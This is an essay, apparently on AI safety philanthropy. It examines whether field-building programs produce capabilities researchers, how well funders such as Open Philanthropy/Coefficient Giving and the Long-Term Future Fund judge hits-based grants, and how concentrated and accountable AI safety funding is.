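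### Alumni who join capabilities work

Critics worry more that the programs train people who go on to capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. In the 2024 MATS survey, one respondent was in capabilities work and about 35 were working or interning on safety. Later career data is less favorable, and a commenter from MATS put the ratio at eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. People who moved into capabilities work may be less likely to answer a survey from a safety program.

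If the average safety recruit does 1 unit of good and the average capabilities recruit does *h* units of harm, then eight safety recruits and one capabilities recruit together are worth 8 − *h*. At that ratio, the program does more good than harm if *h* is less than 8. The commenter from MATS thought that one new safety researcher would offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 was also plausible. That would make *h* 0.01 or 0.1. The main argument for such a low *h* is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so each newcomer adds more.

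This calculation gives the program credit for every placement. BlueDot's figures suggest that only about one in six of its alumni in safety work would otherwise have stayed out of the field, so the eight safety recruits count as about 1.3. If the program is entirely responsible for the one capabilities recruit, it does net harm whenever *h* is above 1.3. The break-even point rises again if that person would have gone to an AI company anyway, as many people with machine-learning skills do.

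It is also hard to tell from a job title whether someone's work does harm. Making a model follow instructions reliably counts as safety work, but it also makes the model a better product. One reply to Thomas-Walters mentioned serious disagreement over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, has been good or bad for AI safety.

Averages may mislead, too, if one person can outweigh hundreds of others. A funder who expects a few exceptional people to do most of the good should also consider that a few could do most of the harm. Suppose a program has 800 alumni in safety, who each do one unit of good, and 100 in capabilities. Of those 100, 99 each do a tenth of a unit of harm, and one founds an AI company that does 800 units of harm. The program's total effect is slightly negative, but a random sample of 72 alumni would have a 92% chance of missing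 the founder.

### Did field-building help create the AI companies?

In the debate that followed Bergal's 2026 essay, one commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of early efforts to get people working on existential risk. The commenter was not sure those efforts were to blame for all three companies, but wrote that if they were, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

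Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly should count the benefits just as broadly. The same early work produced a community with a long public record of worrying about AI, and people now turn to it for advice on what to do. He thinks this may outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

He thinks some kinds of field-building are predictably very good and others very bad, and that a program's effect depends largely on the incentives its recruits will face. He expects programs to do harm if they mostly send people to places where they have reason to build more powerful AI, and to do good if they help others understand what is happening.

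Bergal agrees with Habryka about counting both sides. She doubts that slower AI progress would have given people much more time for useful preparation, and thinks that without the movement the world would face the same risks with less understanding of them. She also thinks that so much money and interest now go into AI for other reasons that today's programs can do little to speed it up.

That last argument is the most useful one for a funder considering a grant now, because a fellowship adds at most a few people to an enormous industry. It does not settle the dispute about the past, which depends on how much sooner powerful AI arrived and what people would have done with the extra time. Funders who credit MATS for Apollo because its founder went through the program should let critics apply the same reasoning to the founders of AI companies.

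Open Philanthropy also funded one of these companies directly. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the research the money would pay for.

The $30 million grant to OpenAI was not a training grant, so it is not evidence about what fellowships do. It does show that a grant's possible harm can be much larger than its cost. The grant may have been a bargain if the partnership made OpenAI more careful, but if the money and endorsement mainly helped OpenAI grow and other companies join a race, the damage could far exceed $30 million. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed without the grant, and people in AI safety still disagree about whether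 it was a mistake.

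## How funders judge these grants and who can hold them to account

Funding long shots pays off only if the funder is good at choosing them. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Wildeford (2016, writing as Peter Hurford) found hits-based giving plausible in principle but warned that with poor selection it turns into "random giving", which does about as much good as the average project in a field. Even in a field with a few superb projects, the average project can do less good than the best charities working on global poverty.

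Suppose one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good per dollar and the other 99 do none. A funder who chooses at random averages 10 units per dollar. To match a proven charity that offers 30, the funder has to find hits three times as often as they would by chance.

### How much a run of failures shows

Good and bad hits-based funders both produce mostly failures, so it should take a long record to tell whether a funder has this skill. If one grant in 20 is a hit, a funder who makes 20 grants will have no hits 36% of the time. If only one in 100 is a hit, that happens 82% of the time. Twenty failures are therefore only 2.3 times as likely from the worse funder, and exactly one hit in 20 is 2.3 times as likely from the better one. A run of 100 failures would be about 62 times as likely from the worse funder.

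Even that assumes people recognize a hit when it happens. If half of all hits go unnoticed, 100 apparent failures favor the worse hypothesis by less than 8 to 1. Field-building hits can also take a long time to appear. Eight years passed between Marius Hobbhahn's first encounter with *Superintelligence* and Open Philanthropy's first grant to Apollo Research.

Wildeford hoped to answer the question sooner by looking at history. He suggested taking the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, adding up the good their greatest successes did, and dividing it by everything they spent. Including the cost of the failures would have avoided the survivorship bias in Karnofsky's examples. If the result was close to GiveDirectly's, a charity that gives cash to poor people, Wildeford would have been "pretty convinced". He offered $1,500 for the study, later raised to $2,000, and a volunteer took it on.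 In August 2017 he reported that it wasn't feasible, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants and the rest usually had none from before 2000.

### What Open Philanthropy's forecasts measured

Forecasts give faster feedback than final results. Open Philanthropy's staff often wrote predictions into their grant recommendations and later marked them true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions across all the funder's causes. Staff had scored 743 of them.

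He measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, only modestly better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%.

The staff's probabilities were mostly realistic; events they called 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, but just eight scored predictions were in that range. Staff were much worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that doing this well takes careful research on each question, whereas staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

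The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and could have scored unclear cases in their own favor. Staff also left many overdue forecasts unscored until a grant came up for renewal, so the 743 that were scored may not be typical. These figures predate most of the growth in Coefficient Giving's AI grants.

The bigger limitation for hits-based giving is that many of the forecasts were about milestones, such as whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months or whether staff would want to renew the grant. A grantmaker can predict these well without knowing which grants will be hits. Even if staff did forecast hits, misjudging the odds would barely affect their Brier scores. Giving every grant a 5% chance of being a hit, when the true chance is 1%, worsens the expected score by only 0.0016.

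### An outside look at 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) checked the outcomes of grants from two of the fund's rounds, at least two years after they were made. He ran brief searches on Google and two discussion forums, mostly without contacting grantees, and compared what he found with what the fund could have expected.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
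| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received about 41% of the money. If all six unclear grants had succeeded, the success rate would be 74%. That is a real possibility, because when Sempere followed up on some grants that seemed to have produced nothing, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find. He put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

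A success rate can't show that, though, because hits-based giving depends on how good the best results are. One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He noted that its value probably depends on whether the videos lead to new researchers, donors or wider social change, but he couldn't measure those effects.

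He also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. If that holds more widely, a track record is one of the few signs a funder can use to choose better than at random. Relying on track records also favors people who can afford to work unpaid before they get a grant.

Sempere shared his full assessments with some of the fund's managers but published only two examples. He thought a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if he had judged them wrongly. He also left out five grants because of a perceived conflict of interest, a sensible precaution, but one that removed nearly a fifth of the grants from the review.

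### Judging a failed bet

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to make and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum could find no sign of the game and pointed out that the money could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children.

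The main evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He added that most early-stage projects produce nothing, and that so much money was available in 2022 that good uses were hard to find. Another manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours. The fund had not tied payments to progress, and the manager was reluctant to reclaim money from someone who had tried and failed.

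A failed project doesn't prove that funding it was a mistake. Judging the decision requires knowing what chance of success the evaluator gave the game and how much good he expected from it. If the chance was 1%, a successful game would have had to do as much good as saving 2,000 to 3,000 lives to match the critic's alternative. That is a demanding standard for a game, but people could at least debate whether the game could have met it.

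They would still disagree about the answer. Two of the fund's managers discussed *Universal Paperclips*, an earlier game about a runaway AI. The game attracted 450,000 players in 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had taken up AI safety work because of it. The other, who had evaluated the Lone Pine grant, knew several people who had learned safety ideas from the game and guessed it was worth more than $100,000.

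One commenter proposed that funders label hits-based grants in advance, so that nobody could apply the term afterward to excuse a failure or choose only the successes for review. The commenter also suggested spending about 2% of grant money on an outside evaluator. A fund giving $1 million a year would then have $60,000 to review three years of grants. A label would be more useful if it included the probability of success, a description of what success would look like and a date for checking. Without those details, a funder could label every grant a long shot, and no outcome could prove it wrong.

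### Scoring grants by judgment

In June 2025, Jason Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders choose grants informally and subjectively. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. He made the argument in the last of seven posts titled *An Activist View of AI Governance*. The series began that year with an appeal for donations, *Please Donate to CAIP*.

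Green-Lowe drew partly on his own experience. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had all turned his organization down. Open Philanthropy wrote that the center's counterfactual impact didn't clear its "especially high bar" for this type of advocacy group, and that it had doubts about the center's "political aptitudes". It gave no scores and didn't say where the bar was. He also looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff at all five funders and found essentially nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

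He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result, such as providing as many apartments as they had promised. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar scoring sheets but remain free to overrule a score if they explained why. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could have paid for this with about half a percent of its AI governance grants.

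Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the matter, and a later account of the center's closure blamed hiring mistakes as well as the funders. "No formal criteria" is also slightly too strong, because Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for AI governance grants, which it weighed "holistically", and managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5.

But people friendly to the funders describe the work in much the same way. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* tells would-be grantmakers that they will mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and once employed the guide's author.

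A scoring sheet works well for homelessness services because an inspector can count the beds. Green-Lowe himself says that AI governance grants produce very little feedback, so a funder couldn't use a sheet to work out how many points a meeting with a senator deserves. But applicants and critics could see from the sheet how much weight the funder gives such a meeting, and could then object.

The usual defense is that unusual ideas do badly under formal procedures, which is why Karnofsky didn't want to require consensus or a full written case. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, approved a grant if its average score was above a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. A proposal that two managers scored +5 and a third scored −2 would average 2.7 and fail, while one that all three scored +3 would pass. But this is an argument against averaging scores. A funder could let one enthusiastic manager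 approve a grant and still publish the reasons.

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, made a similar complaint about strategy. After talking with grantmakers, Kim concluded that major funders had no explicit, written plan to judge proposals against. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that, in her experience, the staff had answers to the big strategic questions or were developing them. Kim said that someone else there had said otherwise a few months earlier, and the grantmaker acknowledged that this might vary between teams. Applicants can't settle the question without seeing the plan.

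Kim wanted funders to judge projects separately from people by publishing detailed plans and then looking for someone to carry them out. One reader replied that founders often work better on their own ideas. Judging projects and people separately would at least show whether a funder had rejected the idea or the applicant.

### Friends, referees and unpublished reasons

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In such a small field, grantmakers are bound to know many of the people they fund. Kim points out that when grantmakers think of a project themselves, they usually look for someone in their own networks to run it.

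Personal recommendations also count for a lot. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the managers gave as one reason for a grant that "multiple people we trust recommended that we fund him". *Grantmaking*, from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a program that considered only researchers nominated by established experts, because FAR.AI had too little time to evaluate others. Open Philanthropy funded the program with $12 million.

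A recommendation from someone who has worked with an applicant is useful evidence, and for a beginner it may be the best available. It also favors people with the right friends. Outsiders can't tell whether a friend received a grant on merit or through favoritism. Disclosing the tie to colleagues, as Karnofsky wanted, helps them make a better decision but gives outsiders nothing to check. A funder could record personal ties when it makes each grant and later compare how friends and strangers did.

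Outsiders also know little about why funders reject proposals. An Open Philanthropy staff member once wrote that most of the guesses they had seen about why the funder declined something were wrong. Funders have good reasons not to publish frank opinions of named people, and writing to every applicant takes time. But if most outside guesses are wrong, it is hard for critics to correct the funder's mistakes or for applicants to learn what to improve.

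The people best placed to criticize often also depend on the funder. Kim, who was at MATS, told the Coefficient Giving grantmaker that this wouldn't have been possible without Coefficient Giving's money. The grantmaker urged Kim to feel free to criticize, but a critic can't know whether criticism will affect a later application.

### Whether other funders are a check

Applicants can try another funder if one is too cautious or has poor judgment, but most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving. Public figures and estimates suggest that it provided about $400 million, or 72%, of the roughly $554 million that eight funders gave to AI safety in 2025. The total may include some money twice because funders give through one another, and Coefficient Giving's figure excludes its unpublished grants. Based on the funders' plans and forecasts for 2026, its share would fall to about 56%, mainly because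 Longview and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give much more.

A lower share for Coefficient Giving won't necessarily mean more independent judgment. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety donors. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, which some AI safety grantees scrutinize. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers about adverse selection, meaning that proposals still looking for money may be ones other funders rejected for good reason. A second funder that takes this warning seriously will be more skeptical of anything Coefficient Giving has turned down, even if the rejection was a mistake.

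Having several funders also protects good projects better than it stops harmful ones. Any funder can fund a project that the others wrongly rejected, but none can stop another from making a harmful grant. If five funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

### Unfunded organizations and unspent money

These problems came up together in the discussion of Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving's May advertisement for new staff. Muehlhauser wrote that when the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. In the comments, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organizations that could use more money.

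Alexander pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him. They investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars, largely based on common-sense judgments about which organizations seem good and underfunded. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it doesn't and the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

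Besides the funding bar and the queue for reviews, Muehlhauser gave two other reasons why a good organization might still need money. Some want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and others found new uses for money soon after their last grant, when staff didn't have time to investigate again. He also said he had specific information that made him doubt some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees. Another commenter replied that it would be very useful to share that information with the fund. Funders are less able to correct one another's mistakes if they keep such doubts to themselves.

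Someone else asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring. Hazell, who had worked there, replied that AI safety grantmakers in general were already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year before. This is plausible given the workload. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At $1 million per grant, the grantmaker would have between two and eight working days for each one, including time spent looking for founders.

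More than 1,500 people applied for the jobs, according to a rejection email one applicant posted. Muehlhauser had said the funder often hires fewer people than planned because it won't lower its standard and managers have little time to train others. A high standard makes sense if judgment separates hits-based giving from random giving, but it also leaves money unspent. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, wanted evidence that the funder's search for founders was working before accepting that it needed more staff, since almost every organization thinks it needs more capacity.
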